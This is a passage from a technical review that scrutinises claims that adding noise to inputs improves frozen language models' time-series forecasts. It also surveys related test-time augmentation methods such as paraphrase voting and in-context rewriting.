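The assumption in step 1 is also doubtful. Yin and colleagues justify it by pointing out that language models are broadly useful, and the published version adds a check on GPT-2 Small (125 million weights). They estimated the Hessian's trace as −0.0046 and took the minus sign as evidence that all its eigenvalues are negative.

An eigenvalue sum of −0.0046 doesn't show that every eigenvalue is negative, since 5, −3 and −2.0046 have the same sum. If all the eigenvalues were negative, none could be below −0.0046, because there would be no positive ones to offset it. But the horizontal axis of the paper's eigenvalue plot runs from −5,000 to 5,000. If the eigenvalues span even a tiny part of that range, the positive and negative ones must nearly cancel.

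The sign of the trace is ambiguous because Yin and colleagues don't specify whether they used the log-likelihood or the training loss. The loss is the negative of the log-likelihood, so switching between them changes the sign of every eigenvalue. The estimation method comes from *Why Transformers Need Adam* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which applied it to the loss. If Yin and colleagues also used the loss, a well-trained model should have a positive trace, and the value of −0.0046 is evidence against their assumption.

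Zhang and colleagues also found that before training, the eigenvalues are spread roughly symmetrically around zero, which would give a trace near zero. Most, but not all, of the negative eigenvalues of the loss disappear during training. A trace this close to zero therefore isn't evidence that a model is well trained.

*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It examined more than 3,000 saved models, with 43 million to 787 million weights, from over 100 training runs. It consistently found directions in which the loss curved downwards, so the models were not at a strict peak of the log-likelihood. The downward curvature was small, usually less than a tenth of the largest upward curvature, so the models were close to satisfying the assumption in relative terms.

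The evidence for larger models is weaker. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, report extremely large negative eigenvalues for OpenAI's open 120-billion-weight model. They call the result only indicative, partly because they don't know what data OpenAI trained it on. *HessFormer* (2025) reports large negative outliers for a 70-billion-weight model based on Llama. Both papers measured the loss on public collections of text, and a model at a peak in the loss on its own training data may not be at a peak on other text.

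Better measurements could not rescue the proof, because the example with one weight satisfies step 1 and still contradicts the conclusion.

### What averaging does to the error

A correct account starts with the average forecast over all possible draws of noise, known as the smoothed forecast:

g(x) = E[f(x + ε)]

Let V be the variance of a single noisy forecast, and let y be the true value. If someone averages m forecasts, each with fresh noise, the expected squared error is

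E[(average − y)²] = (g(x) − y)² + V/m

This follows from writing the error as (g(x) − y) + (average − g(x)) and squaring it. The cross term is zero on average because the second part has mean zero. Of the two remaining terms, the first is the squared error of the smoothed forecast, which more runs cannot reduce, and the second is the variance of the average, which shrinks as m grows.

The same formula applies without added noise, since a language model's forecasts vary between samples. Suppose the true value is 100. Without added noise, the forecasts average 103 and have a variance of 16. With it, they average 101 but have a variance of 25.

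| Method | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 9 + 16 = 25 | 9 + 1.6 = 10.6 |
| Fresh noise for each run | 1 + 25 = 26 | 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 |
| One noisy copy for all runs | 1 + 25 = 26 | 1 + 9 + 1.6 = 11.6 |

Noise slightly increases the expected error of a single run, but it cuts the error by two thirds when ten runs are averaged, though only if each run gets fresh noise. In the last row, 9 of the 25 units of variance come from the noise and 16 from sampling. If all the runs use the same noisy copy, averaging reduces only the sampling part. Yin and colleagues describe using varied noisy copies, which would give NLTS the full benefit, but their algorithm lists only one noise step.

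If the noisy forecasts had averaged 104 instead of 101, adding noise would not have been worthwhile, however many runs were used. With enough runs, noise helps exactly when the smoothed forecast is closer to the truth than the average forecast without noise.

### Which mistakes does smoothing remove?

Smoothing works best on errors that change quickly with the input. The way numbers are written could cause such errors, since the last digit repeats every 10 units. Suppose a model's forecast contains an error of 3 × sin(2πx/10), where x is the latest value in the history. The error reaches 3 units in either direction and repeats every 10 units.

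Gaussian noise with standard deviation s leaves the shape of a wave unchanged but multiplies its height by

exp(−2π²s²/p²)

where p is the distance over which the wave repeats. At s = 2.5, the factor for p = 10 is 0.29, so the error shrinks from 3 to about 0.87. A pattern that repeats every 100 units keeps 98.8% of its height. Noise can therefore remove most of the mistake while barely affecting a real pattern on a larger scale.

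Too much noise also removes the real pattern. In the table, the correct forecast contains a wave of height 20 that repeats every 100 units. The last column is the squared error averaged over all x, with enough runs to make V/m negligible.

| s | Height of the digit error | Height lost from the real pattern | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 4.50 |
| 1 | 2.46 | 0.04 | 3.03 |
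| 2.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 3.58 | 6.42 |

A moderate amount of noise gives the lowest error, which resembles the range Yin and colleagues recommend. But nobody has shown that a frozen model's forecasts contain errors of this kind, and the example doesn't fit all the reported gains. In the milk prompt, α = 0.001 gives s = 0.15. Noise of that size would shrink the digit error by less than 1%, yet the reported MAE fell by 6%. Smoothing could still explain the drop if the error depends on the digits of many values at once, since such an error would shrink faster, but that explanation is less simple.

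Smoothing does not correct a constant error. If a model always forecasts 5 units too high, it will do so for every noisy copy of the input, and the average will also be 5 units too high.

Noise doesn't help a linear forecaster either. Its forecast is a weighted sum, f(x) = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, so zero-mean noise leaves the average forecast unchanged, g(x) = f(x), and adds a variance of s² Σ wᵢ² to each run. For example, a forecaster that takes the mean of the last four values has weights of ¼. With s = 2, the added variance is 4 × 4/16 = 1, so averaging ten runs still adds 0.1 to the expected squared error. Noise can help only if the forecast is a nonlinear function of the input.

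### Bagging

Averaging over altered data is an old idea in statistics. *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) introduced bagging, which draws random samples from a training set, with repeats allowed, trains a predictor on each sample and averages their predictions. With decision trees that predict numbers, bagging reduced the mean squared error by 21% to 46% on five datasets.

Breiman proved that the squared error of an average is never larger than the average squared error of the predictions in it. Suppose three noisy forecasts are 96, 101 and 106, and the truth is 100. Their squared errors are 16, 1 and 36, an average of 17.7, while the squared error of their mean, 101, is 1. But the proof doesn't show that the average is better than the forecast from the original data. If the model forecasts 100.5 without noise, its squared error is 0.25, so adding noise made the forecast worse.

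Whether bagging improves a predictor depends mostly on the predictor's stability. Bagging helps when small changes in the training data cause large changes in the predictions, and it can slightly harm a stable method. In Breiman's simulations of linear regression, bagging reduced the error when the method selected only a few variables, which is an unstable choice, but increased it when the regression used nearly all of them.

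When a frozen model forecasts from a prompt, it adapts to the history in that prompt, so NLTS resembles bagging without the training. Park and colleagues found that small amounts of noise greatly changed some frozen models' forecasts. Such instability is bad for a single forecast, but averaging helps most when forecasts are unstable. The analogy is imperfect because bagging draws samples that imitate the original data, while added noise makes every copy noisier than the original.

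### Dither and randomised smoothing

Engineers use a similar method, called dither, when they convert sound or images to digital form. Rounding to whole numbers always turns 3.3 into 3. If they first add random noise between −0.5 and 0.5, 3.3 becomes 3 in 70% of cases and 4 in 30%. Averaging many of these results gives about 3.3, which recovers the information that a single rounding would lose.

NLTS also adds noise before LLMTime rounds the values, so it could recover lost decimals in the same way. But there is little to recover in the milk prompt, where rounding changes a value by at most 0.5 and the series has a standard deviation of about 151. Dither could plausibly explain a large gain only if the model reacts far too strongly to the last digit.

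Randomised smoothing, a method for protecting image classifiers, uses noise to limit the effect of malicious changes. The program classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. For forecasts, a similar guarantee applies to the average. If all of a model's forecasts lie within a range of width B, and the input changes by a total distance d, the smoothed forecast satisfies

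|change in g| ≤ B × d / (s√(2π))

Suppose the forecasts lie between 0 and 100 and s is 2.5. Changing one value in the history by 1 can then move the smoothed forecast by at most 16 units, however erratic the model is. This guarantee requires no training, so it holds for frozen models. It doesn't cover accuracy, since a model that always forecasts 50 is perfectly stable but can be wrong. Researchers usually train image classifiers on noisy images before using this method, because classifiers that have never seen such noise often make more mistakes when it is added.

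### Why the theory of training with noise does not carry over

A well-known result from *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) seems to support NLTS. Adding a little noise to a neural network's inputs during training has almost the same effect as penalising steep responses to the input. The network learns a smoother function, which often works better on new data.

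For one input, let f be the prediction, t the target, f′ and f″ the first and second derivatives of the prediction, and η the standard deviation of the noise. Expanding the squared error for small noise gives

E[(noisy prediction − t)²] ≈ (f − t)² + η² [ (f′)² + (f − t) f″ ]

The last term of Bishop's printed formula has a factor of ½ that the expansion doesn't produce, but this doesn't affect the argument. The term (f′)² penalizes steepness. The last term disappears, to the same order, once training has brought the network's predictions close to the average target for each input. Training then reduces the error by changing the weights to make f′ smaller.

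In a frozen model the weights cannot change, so f′ stays as it is and (f′)² is simply extra error. Averaging m runs with fresh noise divides it by m:

E[(average − t)²] ≈ (f − t)² + η² [ (f′)²/m + (f − t) f″ ]

Only the last term can now reduce the error. It is negative if the forecast is too high where it curves downwards, or too low where it curves upwards. Yin and colleagues account for the curvature in their proof, but not for whether the forecast is too high or too low. If the model's forecasts are already correct on average, as Bishop's argument requires, the last term averages to zero and noise can only add error.

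### Taking the median

NLTS takes the median of its forecasts instead of the mean, so the formulas above describe it only roughly. The two are the same for a large number of symmetrically distributed forecasts, but occasional large mistakes affect the median less. If five runs give 98, 99, 100, 101 and 400, perhaps because the model wrote an extra digit, the mean is 159.6 and the median is 100. This protection doesn't depend on noise, and LLMTime already has it.

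The median of the noisy runs acts like a majority vote. Suppose that when 600 repeats in the milk series, a model without noise always copies what followed the first 600 and forecasts 626, when the right answer is 534. Suppose also that the model forecasts 534 whenever noise breaks the match. If noise breaks the match in 70% of runs, the mean is about 562 but the median is 534, which removes the error. If noise breaks the match in only 40% of runs, the mean improves to about 589 while the median stays at 626.

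The median can also discard the information that noise was added to recover. In the dither example, 70% of the rounded values are 3, so their median is usually 3 instead of 3.3. The median is also less precise than the mean when forecasts follow a bell curve. With many runs, its variance is about 1.57 times the mean's, so it needs about 57% more runs to be equally precise.

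## Do the reported gains from noise hold up?

The tables in both versions of the NLTS paper contain enough repeated forecasts to test its claims about noise. They suggest that noise gives a modest gain on some series, but the largest reported gains are much less reliable.

### Repeated forecasts of one series

The best evidence that noise helps comes from the experiment with six types of noise on the ETTh2 transformer data. Yin and colleagues ran LLMTime without noise once for each type, which gave six results for the same forecast. The MSE of those six ranged from 0.036 to 0.046 and averaged 0.042. The 30 results with noise averaged 0.032, 23% lower. The MAE fell by 14.5%, from 0.159 to 0.136.

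This comparison uses every noise level and type, so choosing the best setting can't explain the difference. If the results are independent, the gap in MSE is more than four times its standard error, so chance variation between runs is also an unlikely explanation.

However, all 36 results are forecasts of the same 96 hours. Repeating a forecast shows how much the model's random sampling matters, but not whether noise would help at other times. Suppose LLMTime's forecast for these hours is too low and noise raises it. Every noisy run would then look better, but the same upward shift would make the forecast worse in a week when it was already too high.

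A second experiment on the same 96 hours varied the number of runs per forecast. The table shows the MSE of the median forecast.

| Runs | No noise | α = 0.001 | α = 0.02 | Average of five noise levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.067 | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.035 |
| 10 | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.024 | 0.036 |
| 15 | 0.050 | 0.015 | 0.047 | 0.032 |
| 20 | 0.042 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.033 |

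With 10 runs, a noise level of α = 0.02 reduces the error by 43% and α = 0.001 slightly increases it. With 15 runs, α = 0.02 reduces it by only 6% and α = 0.001 by 70%. The true best noise level should not move so far across the range because of five extra runs, so these figures can't show what it is.

The 43% gain also depends on taking the median. When Yin and colleagues took the mean of ten runs instead, the error was 0.036 without noise and 0.037 at α = 0.02. The mean and median of a single forecast should be the same number, but the mean and median columns differ even for one run (0.055 and 0.067 without noise). Either the columns come from separate runs, or the calculation was not done as described.

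In the last column of the table, the error of the noisy forecasts barely changes between one run and 20, although it should fall with more runs if noise works through averaging. The algorithm in the paper implies that all the runs in a batch share the same noisy copy of the series, which may explain why the error doesn't fall.

### A large gain from very little noise

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's MAE on ETTh2 fell by 63%, from 0.176 to 0.065, at α = 0.001. Noise this small hardly changes the prompt, because Yin and colleagues kept three decimals after rescaling. If the rescaled series has a standard deviation of 0.2, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0002, which is a fifth of one unit in the last digit (0.001).

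When the noise is this much smaller than a unit, the share of values that change is about 0.8 times the noise measured in units. Here that is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so about one value in six changes, nearly always by a single unit. A series between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, and even then only about two values in five would change.

The 63% gain could mean that Claude is extremely sensitive to a few final digits. In that case, another random draw of equally small noise could make the forecast much worse, and one good result would not show that noise helps on average. The gain could also have little to do with noise. Claude's six errors, from no noise to α = 0.05, were 0.176, 0.065, 0.065, 0.151, 0.183 and 0.147. Two are at 0.065 and the rest are between about 0.15 and 0.18, as if Claude tended to produce one of two different forecasts. Running the noise-free prompt several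 more times would show whether Claude's error is sometimes 0.065 there too.

### Choosing the noise level

Picking the best noise level on the test data, as the preprint does, would produce apparent gains even if noise had no effect. The six noise-free MAEs on ETTh2 have a standard deviation of 0.011. The lowest of five results drawn from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations below the mean. On ETTh2 that would lower the MAE by 0.013, an apparent gain of about 8%.

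In the preprint, NLTS beat LLMTime on all 18 benchmark series, but taking the best of five noisy results also makes that record less impressive. Even if noise has no effect, the best of five will beat a single noise-free result five times out of six, so it would win on all 18 series about 4% of the time ((5/6)¹⁸ = 0.038).

The results for individual noise levels are harder to dismiss. On each of the five series Yin and colleagues report, the noise-free forecast had a higher MAE than all five noisy ones. If noise had no effect, the chance of this happening on all five series would be 1 in 7,776. But they chose which five series to show. The same pattern could also appear if the noise-free baseline was run earlier or under slightly different settings, because it would be at the same disadvantage in every comparison.

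In the published version, Yin and colleagues describe choosing the noise level on validation data, which is a much better procedure. If noise had no real effect, it would then win about half the time, and the chance of NLTS winning on all 21 series would be one in two million. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on whether they applied the new procedure to every series.

### Differences between the two versions

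The two versions have 18 benchmark series in common. Nine of the NLTS scores changed:

| Series | Preprint MAE | Published MAE | Preprint gain | Published gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GasRateCO2 | 0.106 | 0.039 | 34% | 76% |
| HeartRate | 0.131 | 0.057 | 17% | 64% |
| MonthlyMilk | 0.042 | 0.026 | 32% | 58% |
| IstanbulTraffic | 0.181 | 0.094 | 45% | 72% |
| Electricity | 0.094 | 0.076 | 26% | 40% |
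| ETTm2 | 0.114 | 0.077 | 20% | 46% |
| ETTh1 | 0.052 | 0.108 | 32% | 10% |
| ETTh2 | 0.117 | 0.134 | 21% | 9% |
| Influenza-like illness | 0.106 | 0.109 | 8% | 5% |

On ETTh1, the MAE of the baseline, LLMTime without noise, also changed, from 0.077 to 0.120. The baseline MAE stayed the same on the other eight series.

Nine scores did not change between the preprint and the published version. In the preprint, they were the best results on the test data. If the published scores use noise levels chosen on validation data, the chosen level must have been the best one for the test data, or tied with it, all nine times. With results this variable, it seems more likely that Yin and colleagues kept some of the old scores.

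The published paper is also internally inconsistent. Its main table gives NLTS an MAE of 0.108 on ETTh1, while its appendix still gives 0.052. For ETTh2, the main table gives 0.134, which doesn't match the appendix score for any of the five noise levels.

The appendix reports an MSE of 0.011 and an MAE of 0.127 for LLMTime on the electricity data. This is impossible, because the MSE can never be smaller than the square of the MAE, which here is 0.016. The main table reports an MSE of 0.027, so the appendix value is probably a mistake. The paper links to its code, which may help other researchers find out which scores are right.

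### Data the models had not seen

To rule out contamination, Yin and colleagues also tested artificial series, recent share indices, private data from a mobile network and readings from smart glasses. The artificial series come from Gaussian processes, random functions whose smoothness and repetition depend on a formula called a kernel. The team generated 1,000 series from each of six kernels and forecast the last 30 values of each series.

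| Kernel | LLMTime MAE | NLTS MAE | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | 0.104 | 0.091 | 12% |
| Linear | 0.119 | 0.110 | 8% |
| Matérn | 0.089 | 0.083 | 7% |
| Polynomial | 0.104 | 0.086 | 17% |
| Rational quadratic | 0.096 | 0.086 | 10% |
| Radial basis function | 0.100 | 0.092 | 8% |

These gains are much smaller than the 40% to 76% on some of the benchmark series, but they may be more trustworthy. If the scores are averages over all 1,000 series, lucky and unlucky forecasts largely cancel out. These scores are the same in both versions, so it also matters how Yin and colleagues chose the noise level. If they used one level for all the series from a kernel, choosing the best one would add almost nothing to the gain. If they chose the best level for each series, that alone could produce gains of about this size.

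Memorisation is not a good explanation for the larger gains on the benchmarks. A model that had memorised a series should do worse when noise changes the digits, so contamination would tend to hide a benefit from noise.

There may also be less room for improvement on the artificial series, because part of each future value is random and unpredictable. The best possible forecast for a Gaussian process with a known kernel has a formula, so Yin and colleagues could have calculated how much of the error was avoidable, but they don't report this.

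The results for the eight share-index series vary much more. The reduction in MAE ranges from 0% to 92%, with a median of about 46%, but each test covers only seven time steps. Two series account for 84% of the reduction in the average error.

One of them is the S&P 500 at 15-minute intervals, where the MAE fell from 0.142 with LLMTime to 0.011 with NLTS. LLMTime's MSE on that series was 0.118, which is high for such an MAE and means that a single step caused most of the error. The two figures fit one error of 0.91 and six of about 0.014 each. Without the large error, perhaps from a number with a digit missing, LLMTime would have done nearly as well as NLTS. ARIMA did slightly better than both on this series, with an MAE of 0.010. The tables also leave out the simplest forecast for share prices, which is to repeat the last value.

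On the mobile network data, where each test covers 96 steps, noise reduced the MAE by 5% for user counts and 2% for traffic volume. For the three smart-glasses series, the reductions were 31%, 10% and 11%. Across the six kernels and 13 real series combined, the median reduction is about 12%, compared with 28% on the published benchmarks.

### The conflict with Park and colleagues

Park and colleagues found that noise usually made LLMTime's forecasts worse. The size of the noise alone doesn't explain why their results differ from those of Yin and colleagues. In Park and colleagues' tests on mathematical functions, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 clearly worsened the forecasts. A sine wave between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.35, so this noise corresponds to an α of about 0.003, which is within the range that Yin and colleagues tried.

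The kind of data better explains that part of the conflict. A little noise destroys the exact rule behind a mathematical function, but most real series already contain noise. If the random fluctuations in a series are 10% of its standard deviation, adding noise at α = 0.01 raises them only to √(0.1² + 0.01²), or 10.05%. The added noise therefore hides almost no information, though it still changes the digits.

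But Park and colleagues also found losses on eight real series, which this explanation doesn't cover. These series came from the LLMTime study and have between 144 and 900 values. Some may be the same series that Yin and colleagues used, since AirPassengers has about 145 values and HeartRate about 900. If so, noise had opposite effects on the same data in the two studies.

Park and colleagues don't state how much noise they added, and it may have been much stronger in these tests. If so, both results could be right, with small amounts of noise helping and large amounts doing harm. Park and colleagues also say they added the noise to the dataset, so the future values used for scoring could have been noisy too. That would raise every method's error, but the linear models' errors hardly changed, so noisy scoring values are unlikely to explain the losses.

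The two teams may also differ in how often they drew new noise. Park and colleagues took the median of five forecasts, but they added the noise to the dataset beforehand, so all five presumably came from one noisy copy. If NLTS also uses a single noisy copy, the main remaining differences are that Yin and colleagues used ten runs instead of five and chose the noise level based on its results.

The two papers also compare LLMTime with different models. Yin and colleagues show that NLTS outperforms transformers and other models trained on each dataset, while in Park and colleagues' tests GPT-4o did worse than linear models fitted only to the input sequence. Noise could improve LLMTime without making it as accurate as these linear models. On the full ETTm2 test period, for example, GPT-4o would need to reduce its MAE by 59% to match the better linear model, so a gain of 10% to 20% would not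 be enough.

### Missing controls

Yin and colleagues had 50 NLTS forecasts from which to find a good setting, ten at each of five noise levels, but only ten LLMTime forecasts. A fair comparison would run five noise-free batches of ten and choose among them by the same rule. It would also run the noisy and noise-free forecasts in random order, so that changes to a commercial model over time would affect both equally.

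They also need to separate the effect of noise from the effect of changing the digits. Multiplying a series by 1.01 before encoding would change most of the digits without adding randomness, if the encoding kept its original scale. If this helped as much as noise, the benefit would come from breaking up particular strings of digits.

A smoothing filter would test the opposite idea, that a model does better when the series has less noise. Park and colleagues tried two filters and got mixed results, but nobody has compared filtering with added noise on the same series and model. The NLTS tables also leave out the linear models fitted to one sequence, which take little compute and would show whether the improved forecasts are good enough to use.

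Most of the real-world tests also use only the end of each series. Forecasting from many starting points would show how often noise helps or hurts. Repeated batches at each starting point would separate the effect of noise from the model's sampling variation.

Neither version of the paper has error bars on its main results. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* that accompanies the published paper, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) answered yes when asked whether they had reported descriptive statistics such as error bars or summary statistics. The sections they cite contain single scores and averages across datasets. Averages are summary statistics, but they don't show how much a score would change if someone repeated the experiment.

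No one seems to have independently replicated NLTS. The closest test comes from Liu and colleagues, who added random noise to LLMTime's input as a comparison for their adversarial attack. They forecast 48 steps of ETTh1 from the previous 96.

| Model | MAE without noise | MAE with random noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.213 | 0.219 |
| GPT-4 | 0.202 | 0.213 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.244 | 0.237 |
| Mistral | 0.274 | 0.291 |

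Noise made three of the four models slightly worse, whereas the published NLTS paper reports a 10% gain on the same dataset. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Liu and colleagues set the noise at 2% of the dataset's mean and did not look for a level that helped. This corresponds to an α of 0.02 times the mean divided by the standard deviation, which is within the recommended range only if the mean is no larger than the standard deviation.

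## What else can be done without changing the weights, and when is training better?

Noise injection combines forecasts from several altered copies of a series. Test-time augmentation is a similar method for text, where researchers can reword an input without changing its meaning.

### Rewriting text in a familiar style

O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, used a language model to rewrite unfamiliar texts before a classifier read them. Their method, in-context rewriting, has four steps:

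1. Put 16 texts from the classifier's training data into a prompt, without their labels.
2. Ask the language model to rewrite the new text as if it were one of those examples, four times.
3. Run the classifier on the original text and the four rewrites.
4. Average the five sets of probabilities, or take a vote, and choose the most favoured answer.

They tested three frozen classifiers. BERT and T5 had been fine-tuned on each task, while Falcon-7B, a larger language model, was given 16 labelled examples in its prompt. The sentiment classifiers, for instance, learned from Amazon reviews and were then tested on three other collections of short texts. The table shows accuracy on the shifted data.

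| Change to the input | BERT, sentiment | BERT, toxicity | BERT, news topics | Falcon, sentiment | Falcon, toxicity | Falcon, news topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 53.9% | 88.6% | 46.8% | 59.1% | 25.9% |
| Insert words | 51.7% | 53.1% | 88.9% | 45.8% | 57.3% | 25.0% |
| Substitute words | 51.4% | 52.7% | 88.8% | 43.6% | 58.9% | 24.8% |
| Translate to German and back | 52.4% | 62.1% | 88.5% | 44.0% | 59.1% | 26.9% |
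| Paraphrase | 55.2% | 64.7% | 89.0% | 45.2% | 58.9% | 27.5% |
| In-context rewriting | 57.2% | 61.1% | 89.7% | 43.8% | 58.1% | 27.8% |

Rewriting whole texts helped BERT on all three tasks, and T5 showed the same pattern. Inserting or substituting words mostly hurt. One likely reason is that a program chose the new words by how well they fitted the sentence. "Good" and "bad" both fit "the film was …", so a substitution can reverse the right answer.

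With in-context rewriting, Falcon lost accuracy on sentiment and toxicity. It gained two points on news topics, but its accuracy on the four topics was close to chance with or without rewriting. In-context rewriting makes a text more like the data a classifier learned from. BERT and T5 each learned from a narrow dataset for every task, whereas Falcon had only the examples in its prompt, so the rewrites may have had little to match.

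The news test isolates the effect of style, because the shifted texts are the original articles rewritten as social media posts. BERT scored 94.4% on the articles and 88.6% on the posts. In-context rewriting recovered 1.2 of the 5.9 points lost but lowered accuracy on the original articles by 0.9 points.

Sometimes the rewriting model should do the task itself. When O'Brien and colleagues asked it for answers directly, it scored 71.8% on the shifted toxicity data, higher than any of the classifiers scored with any kind of rewriting. On the other two tasks, BERT and T5 with rewriting were more accurate.

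Rewriting takes a lot of compute, so the team also tried rewriting only the texts about which the classifier was uncertain. They measured uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each answer. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11, while 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give 1.08. With a threshold set on the original data, they rewrote 57% of the sentiment texts for BERT and kept 4.3 of the 5.1 points gained.

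### Voting over paraphrased problems

The usual way to get a more reliable answer to a mathematics problem is self-consistency, which samples many solutions to the same prompt and takes the most common answer. In *Paraphrase and Solve*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) instead asked the model for K paraphrases of the problem, sampled 40/K solutions to each, and took the most common answer among all 40.

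Voting across paraphrases of a prompt can correct an error that more sampling of the original wording would only reinforce. Suppose a model answers the original wording correctly in 30% of samples but gives the same wrong answer in 45%. That wrong answer will usually win, however many samples there are. If four paraphrases have success rates of 30%, 80%, 60% and 20%, and each is sampled ten times, the right answer gets about 19 of the 40 votes, which is enough to win if the wrong answers differ between wordings.

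Paraphrasing can also make a problem harder. In a pilot test with GPT-3.5, 11.7% of paraphrases raised the success rate by more than 25 points, and 13% lowered it by more than 25. The main results show both effects:

| Wording, with 40 solutions in total | GPT-3.5, GSM8K | GPT-3.5, MATH | LLaMA-2 70B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.3% | 59.0% | 58.7% |
| One paraphrase | 72.2% | 55.0% | 51.0% |
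| Eight paraphrases | 79.3% | 59.5% | 60.3% |
| Eight paraphrases, guided by examples | 80.2% | 60.0% | 63.3% |

A single paraphrase did worse than the original wording, but a vote over eight paraphrases did better. The gains are small, since three points on 300 problems is nine problems. The version in the last row also needs labelled data. Zhou and colleagues searched solved problems for eight paraphrases that had raised the success rate by at least 30 points, then used them as examples of good paraphrasing. GPT-4 gained nothing on GSM8K, where it already solved 98% of its problems.

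They report larger gains on hard problems, with GPT-3.5 rising from 24.5% to 39.4% on GSM8K. But they defined hard problems as those with a low success rate under the original wording. Some of those rates were low by chance, so part of the gain would appear even in a second attempt with the original wording.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found less benefit from voting. They tested 13 models without random sampling, so each model gave one answer per wording. On GSM8K, all 13 models were less accurate on average across the wordings than on the original, and voting was less accurate than the original wording for 12 of them. On MATH-500, voting was less accurate for ten.

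Both studies found that a typical paraphrase is harder than the original, but their results differ on whether voting makes up for it. The original wording may have an advantage because models saw it in training. Some paraphrases may also be faulty, although people who checked about 1,250 pairs judged 92% to 98% of them equivalent, and a stricter check did not change the study's conclusions.

Faghih and colleagues also measured the share of questions that a model answered correctly under at least one wording. In some cases this was about 30 percentage points higher than under the original wording. That is the most those paraphrases could add, and achieving it would require knowing which answer is right.

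They then had models write paraphrases and answer with those paraphrases in view. On a set of factual questions, GPT-3.5's share of correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. The main change was that it declined fewer questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted fell from 19% to 15%. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) instead weights each answer's vote according to how much its paraphrase differs from the original.

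*Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) compared paraphrases, typos and plain resampling on newer models. With Claude 4.5 Haiku on six datasets, voting over paraphrases beat a single answer by 1.8 points on average, compared with about 1.2 for typos and 0.9 for resampling. Typos made the answers disagree most often, on 38% of questions compared with 27% for paraphrases. More variation is not always better, because a typo can damage the question.

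The comparison with resampling is somewhat uneven because Kozodoi and colleagues chose the number of answers (two, four or six) separately for each method and dataset. On MMMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, they compared six paraphrases with only two repeated samples. A vote between two answers, with ties broken at random, can't improve accuracy on average. If each answer is right with probability p, the vote is right with probability p² + ½ × 2p(1 − p) = p.

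The benefit also shrank as the models got stronger:

| Method, on MMMLU | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 79.75% | 85.50% | 88.25% |
| Vote over typos | 81.25% | 86.75% | 87.00% |
| Vote over paraphrases | 82.50% | 87.50% | 88.50% |

The gain for Opus is one question out of 400. Using a better model also helped more than voting, since Haiku with paraphrases was still less accurate than Sonnet with one answer.

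### Rewriting code when the model seems unsure

Code allows safer rewrites than ordinary language, because a program can check that the new version behaves the same. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *On-the-Fly Input Adaptation for Reliable Code Intelligence*, propose the following procedure:

1. Run the model and estimate how reliable its prediction is.
2. If the estimate is above a threshold, keep the prediction.
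3. Otherwise, rewrite the code without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables or restructuring loops.
4. Search through the rewrites for the one with the highest reliability estimate, and use the model's prediction for that version.

A second version slightly changes the model's internal representation of the code instead of the code itself. In preliminary tests, two small models, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, had to detect security vulnerabilities.

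| Method | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | Extra time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 63.4% | 63.0% | none |
| Rewritten code | 71.5% | 65.3% | 50 to 59 seconds |
| Changed internal representation | 76.8% | 68.3% | 2 to 3 seconds |

The reliability estimate is the weak point. Rathnasuriya and Yang tested existing uncertainty measures on two larger models, DeepSeek-Coder-7B and CodeLlama-7B, and scored each measure by AUC, the probability that it rates a wrong prediction as less certain than a right one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the reported scores for vulnerability detection ranged from 0.56 to 0.62. For writing code, the measure designed for models whose internals are inaccessible scored about 0.5.

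An estimate this poor would often flag correct predictions, miss wrong ones, and guide the search poorly. The accuracy gains were measured on other models, so they don't show that the whole procedure would work on DeepSeek-Coder or CodeLlama. A comparison with randomly chosen rewrites would show how much the estimate contributes.

### Patches and trends in forecasting prompts

A forecasting prompt can also present a series differently without changing its values. *Forecasting Time Series with LLMs via Patch-Based Prompting and Decomposition* (Bumb, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) proposes PatchInstruct, a prompt that tells the model to split the series into overlapping patches of three values, list the latest patch first, and forecast from the patches. For example, the series 5, 6, 8, 7, 9 becomes (8, 7, 9), (6, 8, 7), (5, 6, 8).

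They tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o with 96 past values. S²IP-LLM, the comparison method, trains additional components around a language model. These are some of the mean absolute errors:

| Series | Steps ahead | Plain prompt | PatchInstruct | S²IP-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 1 | 0.043 | 0.029 | 0.056 |
| Weather | 4 | 0.085 | 0.113 | 0.105 |
| Weather | 12 | 0.221 | 0.137 | 0.182 |
| Traffic | 1 | 3.18 | 2.76 | 2.41 |
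| Traffic | 4 | 2.87 | 1.89 | 2.61 |
| Traffic | 12 | 7.72 | 5.89 | 3.85 |

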